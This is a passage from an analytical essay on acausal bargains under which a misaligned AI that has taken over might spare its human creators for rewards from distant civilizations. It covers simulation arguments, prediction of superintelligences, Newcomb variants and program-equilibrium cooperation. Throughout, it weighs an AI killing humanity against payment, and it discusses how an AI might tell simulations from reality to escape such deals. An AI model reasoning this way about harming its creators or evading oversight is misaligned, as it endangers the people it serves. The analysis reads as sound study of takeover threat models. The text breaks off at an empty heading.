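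The general calculation is short, though Matolcsi gives only the reasoning in words. Let p be the share of all misaligned AIs that belong to a particular type, meaning that they have the same goal and make the same decision. Let q be the share of all payments that go to that type. If AIs of this type spare their creators, the cost to them in total is proportional to p × c, and the reward is proportional to m × r × (h − f) × q. Dividing both by p gives the condition under which sparing is the better policy for that type:

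m × r × (h − f) × q/p > c

This is the accuracy condition with the reward multiplied by q/p. When q equals p for every type, the multiplier is 1 whether there are four types or 2^100.

Soares had considered random choice himself. He imagined that one branch in a billion contains a far more competent civilization, which tosses 30 quantum coins to select one of the billion that died and spends a millionth of its resources on it. Each dead civilization could then expect about a quadrillionth of a universe. (Soares wrote a quintillionth, which would still be tens of thousands of stars.) He accepted that this would be enough to keep a civilization going, but objected that the coins would choose among plausible dead civilizations, most of which never existed. The two men therefore disagreed about how far q differs from p, not about the number of possible AIs.

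Another commenter thought that errors of this kind would cancel out. He compared the problem to resurrecting a dead person by generating a random file. Any one attempt will almost certainly produce somebody else, but if people in enough branches try it, everyone comes back somewhere. Similarly, a wrong model of our AI would be a correct model of another AI. The errors cancel only if that other AI exists, because a reward meant for an AI that arises nowhere doesn't benefit the AIs that do arise.

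### How much a bad sample loses

A type that draws half its fair share of payments loses one bit, and a type that draws a quarter loses two. In general the loss in bits is log₂(p/q). The average loss for a misaligned AI comes from weighting each type's loss by how common the type is:

average loss = the sum, over all types, of p × log₂(p/q)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It is zero if the payments match the AIs exactly and positive otherwise.

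Suppose four types of AI arise equally often, but a distant agent considers eight types plausible and can't tell which four are real. It spreads its rewards evenly over all eight. Each real type makes up a quarter of the AIs but gets an eighth of the rewards, so q/p is one half and the average loss is one bit. An offer of ten planets is then worth five, and the prediction gap has to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1.

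This example also shows which part of the uncertainty cancels. Naming one of the payer's eight types takes three bits. Two of them identify which of the four real types an AI belongs to. These don't reduce anyone's reward, because each type's share of the payments shrinks by the same factor as its share of the AIs. Only the third bit reduces rewards. The commenter's 100 bits measured how varied the AIs are, so they all cancel. Soares's 50 and 1,000 bits are estimates of the uncertainty that does reduce rewards.

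The loss varies by type if some types are more common than others. Here the distant agent still spreads its rewards over eight types, but the four real ones make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of all AIs. The last two columns are based on an offer of ten planets in exchange for one at equal measure.

| Type | Share of AIs (p) | Share of payments (q) | q/p | Ten planets are worth | Gap must exceed |
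|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| E to H | none | 1/8 each | – | – | – |

The average loss is 1.25 bits, and the most common type has the largest loss. The average can mislead, because the survival of the AIs' creators depends on how many AIs have a multiplier large enough to meet the condition. If the payer had never thought of type D, AIs of that type would have no reason to spare anyone and the average loss would be infinite, but seven in eight AIs would still have an offer worth considering.

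If payers predict conduct perfectly and the paying worlds are of equal measure, an offer of ten planets for one is still worth accepting after a loss of up to 3.3 bits. The limit is 6.6 bits for Greenblatt's offer and, if there are no aliens, nearly 9 for Matolcsi's payment for a year's delay. These limits are small compared with Soares's figures, so the bargain would fail if his figures described the error in payers' guesses about goals.

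They may not describe that error, because Soares was estimating how hard it is to identify exactly which civilizations fell, and a payer that makes paperclips only has to get the goals right. Suppose that types E to H are invented civilizations whose AIs want the same things as the AIs of types A to D, respectively. Payments meant for E then benefit A, and in the example with four equally common types the whole loss disappears. Grouping AIs by goal can never increase the divergence, and it may reduce it a great deal. Nobody can work out where the particles in the gas are, but its pressure is easy to predict. An AI's goals are more like the pressure if they depend mainly on broad facts about how people train AIs. If they depend on accidents of a single training run, and each accident produces a goal that no other run would produce, they are more like the positions of the particles, and the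 loss could be enormous. Neither Soares nor Matolcsi had evidence to settle this.

### Why Soares changed his mind

Matolcsi had a separate reply for the version of the bargain that uses simulations. He asked readers to imagine a universe with only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in a simulation run by aliens, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in the original world. Neither knows whether it is in the simulation. God tells them that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, and that the other will get nothing for giving up a planet. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, even though the aliens had never heard of corkscrews.

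Soares thought the argument depended entirely on God's announcement. A real AI would have to judge for itself how likely it was to be simulated. He estimated that the probability of its being in a simulation of its particular history was about 2^−N times the probability of its being in an original world with that history, where N is the entropy of the simulators' guesses. There are so many histories they might have simulated that they probably didn't choose this one.

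Matolcsi objected that the AI doesn't know which histories are real either. Suppose half of all civilizations solve alignment, and each of these runs two simulations of a world where an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one. A young AI that knows only this should put the chance that it is simulated at two thirds. It will later learn many details, such as the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it. Some of these may be very unlikely in the real worlds, but the AI can't tell which, so it should consider each detail as likely in a simulation as in a real world and keep its estimate at two thirds.

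The thread then stalled, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. Soares accepted in principle, but Matolcsi persuaded him while they were working out the terms in private. Soares then posted a retraction, calling his claim that simulators can't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

Soares argued that the simulators don't need to guess at histories because they can use real ones. A civilization that controls a large region of space could watch for other species evolving there and wait until one is about to launch a misaligned AI. That AI is a product of real physics, so using it as the sample adds almost no invented detail. Soares noted that the simulators may have no such neighbours, or may be unable to hide from them without using many resources, but he thought it was enough that this would be possible in some worlds.

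His other reason applies to payers who do have to guess. If their simulations are convincing, misaligned AIs as a group end up controlling more by accepting the offer than by refusing it, so an AI that can't tell whether it is simulated can expect to gain by accepting. The payer's bad guesses lower an AI's estimate of the chance that it is simulated only if the AI can see that they are bad. In the example with four equally common real types and eight plausible ones, suppose there is one simulated AI for each real one. An AI of type A that knew all the shares would put its chance of being simulated at one third, because its type makes up a quarter of the real AIs but only an eighth of the simulated ones. An AI that knew there were eight plausible types, but had no idea which four were real, would put it at one half.

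An updateless AI might reach the same result without any simulations. Before taking its own existence into account, it would think its type no more likely to exist than any other. An updateless paperclip maximizer would therefore also value the paperclips that distant agents make as rewards in cases where no paperclip maximizer arises. Those paperclips make up for the rewards meant for the wrong type of AI.

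Soares made his second reason conditional on the AI being unable to predict a difference between the values of simulated AIs and real ones. Matolcsi's scheme fails this condition in some cases. He would refuse on moral grounds to create an AI that is constantly miserable and can never become glad that it exists. An AI in that state could infer that no simulator like Matolcsi had made it, and that it was free to kill everyone. An AI could infer the same if its goals were so repellent that no decent payer would fund them or any substitute. A better sample wouldn't help in these cases, because the payers deliberately leave such AIs out.

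### Selling humans to the neighbours

Soares accepted Matolcsi's argument but not his conclusion. He argued that a payer has no need to hide if it is going to find real AIs in its own region. Matolcsi's payer watches in secret and gives the AI two stars if the AI gave one to its creators. The payer could instead introduce itself, buy the creators from the AI for one star, and give them another to live on. Soares called this "sale to local aliens" and thought the whole scheme reduced to it.

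A sale of this kind removes the problem of unknown goals, since the buyer can ask the AI what it wants. The AI still has to predict, early on, that someone will want to buy. But it has a reason to keep only what buyers will pay for, and recordings of people's brains might do as well as living people. Soares thinks "the AI kills us all" is a fair description of a future in which humanity survives as files for sale. He also expects many buyers to have strange purposes. Some would be kind, but he suspects they would mostly act on their own values, without checking whether the people they bought would have done the same for them. He conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of aliens who would buy out of something like a contractual obligation is vanishingly small.

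Matolcsi still wanted successful civilizations to run artificial simulations as well. An AI may eventually discover that there are no friendly aliens within its reach, and if it expects buyers only among its neighbours, it then has no further reason to keep anyone. But if it knows that civilizations also simulate worlds like its own, the absence of neighbours is much weaker evidence that there are no buyers.

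### A reasoner that recognises real histories

After the retraction, another commenter argued that Soares had conceded too much. Most of the histories a distant agent finds plausible occur nowhere, so if it simulates some of them at random, it will mostly create worlds that physics alone would almost never produce. The commenter considered a Solomonoff inductor, an imaginary reasoner with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it sees and gives simpler ones more weight. Before looking around, the inductor would give a good deal of probability to being in one of these noticeably artificial worlds. But if it then found itself in a history to which physics gives substantial measure, and worked out that no distant agent had simulated that exact history, it could conclude that it was not in a simulation.

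In the earlier example, this reasoner would know which four types are real, and with realistic numbers its q/p would be close to zero. The commenter admitted that no limited mind could tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, and was unsure how far the argument applies to limited minds.

Soares agreed that the difference in entropy would make it hard for anyone, even another superintelligence, to fool a superintelligence in this way. The simulators could tamper with the AI's internal checks, but he thought this would strain the bargain and come close to a threat. If the AI can't be fooled, the simulators' purchasing power "drops dramatically". But he considered the point more or less moot, because payers could still hide from real aliens in their own region.

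This answer seems right but limited. A species that evolved on a real planet has a real history, so even a perfect reasoner would find nothing artificial in it, and could discover the distant agent offering the reward only by locating that agent. But the bargain then depends on civilizations whose neighbours are about to lose control of an AI. Agents without such neighbours have to guess, and their offers will persuade only AIs that can't tell how good the guesses are.

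## Computing what a superintelligence will choose

A distant civilization may know which AIs arise and what each one wants, and still not know which ones spare their creators. Many people doubt that anyone could work this out, because they think nobody can predict something far more intelligent than themselves. The strength of this objection depends on who is making the prediction.

The agents offering planets as rewards are mature civilizations with superintelligences of their own, so the argument depends on one superintelligence predicting another. Humans today can't work out what a particular superintelligence would do, but the bargain doesn't depend on human forecasts, which matter only to people who want to know whether an AI would spare us.

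Such a civilization may still be weaker than the AI it is trying to predict. The AI may control more matter or have spent longer thinking, or the civilization may be willing to devote only a little computing power to trade. The argument is simplest with a predictor at least as powerful as the AI, but the bargain would apply to many more AIs if a weaker predictor could predict them well enough.

### Foreseeing the win without the moves

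The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a kind of uncertainty named after him. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. Another Arbital article, *Vinge's Principle*, adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of how the game will end.

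The first article sharpens the point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that in every position you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You expect the same moves from both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and your chances are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So your predictions of a clever agent's next move can leave out a good deal of what you know about the outcome it is working toward.

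Predicting whether a paperclip maximizer will spare its creators is more like predicting a chess player's moves than predicting who will win. This is true even though the question has only two answers and concerns the state of the world rather than the steps that lead to it. The maximizer would spare its creators only as a means to more paperclips elsewhere, much as a chess player gives up a pawn for a better position. Whether Deep Blue will give up a pawn in its first twenty moves is also a yes-or-no question, and we can't answer it just by knowing that Deep Blue plays to win.

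Some cases are much easier to predict. If an AI expects no reward and cares nothing for humans, it will use the Earth for something else, and a predictor needs no special intelligence to see why. If it expects a reward worth a thousand times what it gives up by sparing humans, and its decision theory counts that reward, it will probably spare them. The hard cases are those where the reward is worth barely more than what the AI gives up, because the decision then depends on its exact estimates of who is offering the reward and how well they predict.

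Arbital acknowledges that a stronger player may be entirely predictable in a very simple, closed domain where the best play is already known. For example, a superintelligence can't play noughts and crosses better than a careful child. A generous offer likewise makes the AI's best choice easier to identify. This gives distant agents a second reason to be generous, since a large reward should reduce prediction errors as well as tolerate more of them.

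However, a distant agent can never completely rule out other choices. The AI may know of a rival bid that the agent has never considered, or find a way to satisfy the terms using fewer resources, like the recordings of brains that Soares expects an AI to keep for sale. If the agent predicts that an AI will turn down an excellent offer, it should suspect that the AI has found something better, as it would if Deep Blue made a surprising move.

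### What the theorems rule out

Two ideas from the theory of computation seem to make prediction hopeless even for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy cites both in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) to argue that humans can't foresee what advanced AI will do.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't. It states that no single method can tell correctly for every program whether the program has the property. Eventually outputting "spare" is such a property. If somebody had a method that always detected it, they could use the method to find out whether any program P finishes. They would write a new program that runs P and then outputs "spare" if P finishes, and apply the method to that. But Alan Turing had already shown that no method can tell for every program whether it finishes, since one could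 write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

The other idea is computational irreducibility, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram popularized. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to compute roughly a million steps.

Neither Rice's theorem nor computational irreducibility prevents a distant agent from running one AI for a limited time. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever. But if an AI is certain to decide within a trillion steps, running it for that long will show what it decides. Irreducibility means only that this may take about as much computation as the AI's own thinking.

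The theorem also allows methods that are right about most programs, or that sometimes give no answer. Suppose a distant agent can work out the policies of only one AI in five, makes no mistakes about those, and rewards none of the others. An AI that can't tell whether it is one of the readable ones has a 20% chance of a reward if it spares its creators and no chance if it doesn't. The prediction gap is therefore 0.2, twice the 0.1 needed for an offer of ten planets for one at equal measure.

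There is no shortcut to predicting the details of an irreducible process, but its large-scale behaviour may still be predictable. Yampolskiy quotes the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change in steps by a fixed rule. They built coarser automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of irreducible ones without tracking the small-scale details. This doesn't show that an AI's treatment of its creators is part of the large-scale behaviour that such a shortcut could predict.

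Yampolskiy also gives his own proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof is about unaided people, but the agents offering rewards have superintelligences to help them. Even for people, it is doubtful that predicting an agent requires being as smart as it is. If Deep Blue always plays the same move in the same position, someone with a second copy of the program can predict every move it makes while being terrible at chess. The proof also concerns predicting specific actions precisely and consistently. Guessing by coin toss whether an AI spares its creators will be right half the time, and a person could be right 55% of the time without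 being superintelligent.

Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction may be possible. He proposes measuring unpredictability by how far the predictor's beliefs shift once the answer is known, and suggests as a rule of thumb that this shift is proportional to the difference in intelligence. The rule can't hold for a question with few possible answers. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you consider them equally likely, learning its move gives you about 4.3 bits of information. If you have no idea whether an AI will spare its creators and put the chance at one half, learning the answer gives you one bit, however intelligent the AI is.

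He also quotes a more optimistic view from Bostrom, who thought that the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence would largely determine what the world looks like afterwards. Since only a fairly small number of values are plausible, there might be few outcomes to consider. Ordinary economic reasoning might also predict some aspects of how competing superintelligences behave. Bostrom was discussing how the world would be arranged in the long run, which is easier to foresee than whether an AI will make one small sacrifice. But if an AI has a clear offer and can calculate its value, economic reasoning may be enough to predict that choice too.

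Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible. That may be right, but the bargain doesn't depend on perfect safety.

### The cost of running the AI

If a mature civilization can't predict an AI's choices by reasoning alone, it could try running the AI. In his 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, Bostrom used an estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. A large training run in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the planet-sized computer could repeat it about two quadrillion times a second. If an AI capable of taking over the world needs a million times more computation to train, the computer could still train two billion such AIs every second.

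This power could also reduce some of the uncertainty about which AIs arise. Suppose an AI's origin depends on chance events with even odds, and a civilization wants to repeat the 2025 training run once for every combination of outcomes. With 50 events, the planet-sized computer would need about half a second. With 75, the number in Soares's example about quantum luck, it would need about seven months. With 100 it would need 20 million years, and with 1,000 no computer could finish. These runs would show what each combination produces, but not which combinations physics makes common, so they wouldn't by themselves answer Soares's objection about sampling.

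These figures cover only the training. To see whether the AI spares its creators, the civilization also has to simulate a world for it to take over, with people, markets and other machines. The people might take little computation. Bostrom estimated that the mental activity of everyone who has ever lived amounts to at most 10^36 operations, which the same computer could perform in a millionth of a second. The physical surroundings could take far more, especially if the AI examines them closely enough to find flaws in the simulation.

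It would take less computation to watch the AI in simple tests and infer what it would do after a takeover. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* highlights an old problem with such inferences, that an agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its beliefs and preferences. Good behaviour in the tests would therefore still be weak evidence.

Chance during training is another problem. Developers usually start a model from random numbers and show it the training data in a random order, and different draws may produce AIs with different policies. A civilization that repeats the training many times can learn what proportion of the resulting AIs spare their creators. But it can't learn what one AI in another world does unless it happens to reproduce that AI's draws. This matters less in Matolcsi's scheme, where the civilization watches each simulated AI and rewards that same AI.

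The figure for training also leaves out the thinking the AI does later. An AI that has turned a planet into a computer can perform 10^42 operations a second. If it spends a year deciding what to do with its creators, a civilization with one such computer may need a year to repeat its thinking. If the AI uses computers spread over many galaxies, a civilization that sets aside a single planet for predictions can't repeat that thinking. The civilization can still run the AI's earlier thinking, so a decision the AI makes while it has little computing power is much easier to predict than one it puts off until it has a lot.

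### When the AI can simulate its predictor

A large advantage in computing power can leave an AI worse off. The philosopher Gary Drescher described this difficulty, which decision theorists call "agent simulates predictor". It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the person choosing between the boxes has far more computing power than the predictor.

1. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, so it reasons about the agent in general terms. It will put $1 million in the large box if it concludes that the agent takes only that box.
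2. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's reasoning from beginning to end, and so finds out whether the large box is full.
3. Whichever answer it gets, the agent now regards the contents as settled. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can't follow every step of the agent's calculation, but it can follow the argument in steps 2 and 3. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the large one empty.
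5. The agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent, unable to run the predictor's reasoning, might have taken one box and left with $1 million.

In the bargain over the Earth, the agent is an AI that controls a universe, and the predictor is a civilization that devotes far fewer resources to prediction. If the AI can work out exactly what the civilization concludes, it may treat the ten distant planets as already promised or already refused, and use the Earth either way. Because the civilization can foresee this, it offers nothing.

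A formal version, which *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits to Vladimir Slepnev, shows that computing power is only part of the difficulty. The agent and the predictor are both programs that search for mathematical proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1 million, and so on down, and makes the choice named in the first proof it finds.

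Suppose first that the agent has the stronger axioms but can search only for proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor has the weaker axioms and unlimited time. The agent can prove that the predictor will find a proof that the agent takes one box if and only if the agent does take one box, so it can prove that if it takes one box, it will find $1 million inside. The agent therefore takes one box, the predictor proves that it will, and the box contains the money.

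If the agent instead has unlimited time and the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can trace every step of the predictor's limited search. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor quickly proves all of this and leaves the box empty.

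The first agent does well because it can show, without working through the predictor's search, that the predictor will be right about it. The second can work through the search but can't show that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so its decision to take both boxes is defensible, according to a comment under the post. An AI with enormous computing power might therefore still keep the bargain if it had good general reasons to trust distant predictors and acted on them.

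The AI could also make itself unpredictable by simulating the predictor and doing the opposite of its prediction, as in Turing's proof. But an AI that wants the reward has no motive to do this, and the predictor has no reason to expect it.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, proposed a solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them and improves those probabilities as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough results to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it uses the better results. A weaker predictor can't reproduce the long calculation, but it can reproduce the brief one and find out which policy the agent chose. When the agent chooses, it doesn't know what the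 predictor will do. It chooses a policy of taking one box because the predictor will respond to the policy, and it expects this one to earn more money.

An AI could treat its creators in the same way. After a little thought, it could adopt a policy of sparing them if a simple argument showed that distant agents were likely to reward it, and save its longest calculations for other matters. The AI gains by basing this decision on a simple argument because a civilization with less computing power could work through the same argument.

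How the predictor uses its forecast affects how well the agent behaves. Demski considers a predictor that fills the large box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent does best by taking one box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes the rest of the time, and gets an average of almost $50 on top of the million. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box. A civilization that rewarded every AI above a similar cutoff could leave AIs with a reason to kill their creators about one time in twenty. If it instead offered ten planets in exchange for one, scaled by its confidence that the AI would spare its creators, each percentage point added to the probability of sparing them would gain the AI a tenth of a planet and use up a hundredth of one.

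Another of Demski's examples is closer to the situation of an AI and its makers. A creator wants an agent that plants flowers, examines its code carefully, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent's goals have nothing to do with flowers and planting is a burden to it, but it would rather plant them than never exist. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it will choose to plant. If it starts out knowing facts about itself, or anything it can see and hear, it can infer that the creator has already decided to run it, and Demski's method no longer solves the problem so easily. A real AI will know that it exists before it considers any bargain, but it may still not know what distant agents have concluded, which is the ignorance the method needs here.

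Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". The agent has to think long enough to form sensible beliefs but stop before it learns the facts that would tempt it to break the bargain, and he has no principle for choosing when to stop. According to a comment on his post, an AI that commits too early might hand control to agents that we don't think exist, while one that commits too late might miss out on cooperation with agents in other worlds. The policy is also fixed once chosen, so an early mistake may be permanent. The problem therefore has a solution in principle, but an AI could easily miss it by thinking slightly too long.

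### Reputation in logical time

A later post, Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018), gives a more general account of how agents could learn about each other by reasoning. A chess player considering a bishop move imagines how the game would continue, sees that it ends in defeat, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the imagined one, even though the imagined one never took place. Demski would say the real game comes later in logical time, which places each calculation after the ones it depends on. An agent that predicts another is trying to come later than the other in this order. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and doesn't want it taken too seriously.

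Demski applies it to Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he believes they will pay him on arrival. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman has never met the hitchhiker, but he has seen many similar people and knows how their expressions related to what they did, so their behavior has in effect given the hitchhiker a reputation.

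A distant civilization could also judge an AI by examining similar takeovers that are simple enough to calculate, including ones by the same AI with less time to think. Demski suggests that such cases can serve as the earlier rounds of a repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. People who play it repeatedly can use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Agents that understand logical time could do this in a game they play only once. Each would look at what the other does in simpler versions of the game, and cooperate if the other cooperates there.

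Acausal reputation therefore works somewhat like a shopkeeper's record of giving honest change. The civilization calculates how the AI behaves in simpler takeovers and treats that behavior as its record. If the AI kills its creators in those takeovers, it also has a bad reputation in all the ones that are too complex to calculate.

The account also explains how a weak predictor could succeed. Demski says that if an agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, a logical inductor that has run for a relatively short time can learn to predict its decisions accurately, even those the agent will make with much more computing power. The inductor will sometimes be wrong, because any method other than running the actual calculation can err. These errors don't undermine the bargain as long as the prediction gap remains large enough.

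The pattern of good conduct is most likely to break at the AI's final decision. An AI that has grown beyond anything distant agents can model may see that this decision won't affect how they judge other versions of it, so it would have no reputation left to protect. If distant agents expect this, they should put less trust in good conduct by its simpler versions. An AI that decided how it would act while it was still simple would avoid the problem.

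Demski points to the folk theorem, a result in game theory that almost any outcome of a repeated game can be stable, including one in which the players nearly always betray each other. Logical time therefore shows how sparing could earn an AI a good reputation, but it doesn't guarantee that AIs and distant civilizations will arrive at that outcome. Both also have to learn from compatible sets of simpler cases. A commenter on Demski's post, dranorter, pointed out that agents may be unable to agree on an imaginary history of their game, or may have no incentive to. An AI might regard its conduct in a crude simulation as irrelevant to its reputation, while the civilization deciding whether to reward it has no other evidence.

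## Two agents predicting each other

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, only the predictor has to predict, since the person choosing already knows how it fills the boxes. In the bargain over the Earth, both sides have to predict each other. The payer pays if it predicts that the AI spares its creators, and the AI spares them if it predicts that the payer pays. If the payer simulates the AI, the simulated AI has to predict the payer. If it does so by simulating the payer, that simulation contains another payer simulating another AI, and so on without end.

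General reasoning doesn't obviously settle the matter either, because both agents would have predicted each other correctly whether the AI spares and the payer pays, or the AI kills and the payer keeps its planets.

The bargain has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the AI gives up one planet if it spares people, and the payer would give ten planets for the survival of people elsewhere and still think it a good deal. Whatever the other does, the AI has one more planet if it kills, and the payer has ten more if it doesn't pay. Yet both prefer sparing with payment to killing without it. Here, cooperating means sparing or paying, and betraying means killing or withholding payment.

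### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied one-shot games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits a different program against it is betrayed and gets at most the payoff for mutual betrayal.

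Tennenholtz proved that the same trick can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the bargain over the Earth, these outcomes would include every transfer from one planet up to the most the giver would agree to. The theorem doesn't narrow these down to one amount.

Comparing texts is a fragile way to cooperate. If someone adds a comment to one copy of the program, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two versions betray each other. An AI built by humans and a civilization in another world have practically no chance of running identical code, so they need a method that depends on what the other program does, not how it is written.

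### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise betrays. If the axioms are sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that betrays it. It is less clear what happens when two FairBots play each other. Each one's cooperation seems to depend on a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail.

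Slepnev first showed that both succeed. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
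3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 2 both are true.
4. Anyone can prove step 3 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.
5. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do by default. Suppose two programs cooperate unless they can prove that the other betrays. The same steps, with "betrays" in place of "cooperates", show that these apparently friendlier programs betray each other.

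FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though it would gain more by betraying them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but betrays unconditional cooperators. If distant agents rewarded every AI, making the prediction gap zero, an AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would kill its creators. A distant agent that reasoned like PrudentBot would give nothing to an AI that was going to spare its creators anyway.

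No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write another that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues also found versions of FairBot that are so slow to cooperate that PrudentBot never achieves mutual cooperation with them. They claimed to have shown that cooperation in a one-shot dilemma is possible, but not that intelligent agents would cooperate in a real one, because the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

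*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) deals with part of the computation problem. Critch's FairBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed number of characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are high enough. All of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked had at first guessed the outcome wrongly or given an invalid argument.

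Critch's result also covers programs that differ from each other. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it could find a proof, within a certain limit, that its partner cooperates. The limit grows with the length of the partner's code. Any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are high enough. They would have to find the proof by insight, as Slepnev did, which seems reasonable to expect of a superintelligence. Trying every possible text wouldn't work, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^100 texts of only 50 characters.

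Critch also imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, but the second program still can't gain by printing "betray", because the first cooperates only if it has proved that the second does. No program, therefore, can betray a FairBot that cooperates with it. The argument would be the same if the two rooms were in different worlds, as long as each program had the other's code.

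### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) ended the regress without using proofs. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other player's program would respond to it and copies that response.

Suppose the small probability is 5% and both players use this program. At each level of simulation, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating anything further, so the chain has 1/0.05 = 20 levels on average, counting the program at the top. Only about one chain in 170 goes past 100 levels, and the chance that a chain never ends is zero. The program at the bottom cooperates and each program above copies the one below it, so both players always cooperate.

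A little algebra shows how the 5% decides between the two consistent outcomes. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two players cooperate. If each simply copied the other, the only requirement would be that p = q, which holds if both always cooperate, if neither ever does, and for everything in between. With the 5% chance, the requirements are

p = 0.05 + 0.95q and q = 0.05 + 0.95p

and the only solution is p = q = 1.

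Against a partner that never cooperates, the program still cooperates 5% of the time. A payer that used it to offer ten planets would therefore give an average of half a planet to an AI that always kills. An AI that always spares would get all ten, so the prediction gap would be 0.95. Reducing the chance of cooperating outright to 1% would cut the average gift to an AI that always kills to a tenth of a planet, but it would lengthen the average chain to 100 levels, each of which might require running a superintelligence until it reaches a decision.

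An AI that used the program would spare its creators 5% of the time even if the payer never paid. Paying raises that chance by 95 percentage points, so a payment of ten planets makes sense only if the payer values sparing the creators at more than about 10.5 planets.

The two sides don't have to use the same method, since a FairBot that looks for proofs also cooperates with Oesterheld's program. But simulation may be more practical for AIs built from neural networks, which are so opaque that proving anything about their decisions would be very hard. Another advantage, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, is that programs based on simulation treat two partners alike if the partners act alike.

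The method becomes harder to use with more than two players. If three programs each have an independent 5% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulate both of the others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level, and the computation has about a 95% chance of never finishing. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to more players and to cases in which cooperation depends on private information, but it lets players reveal that information to one another, which an AI and the agents rewarding it can't do.

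### Partners that toss coins

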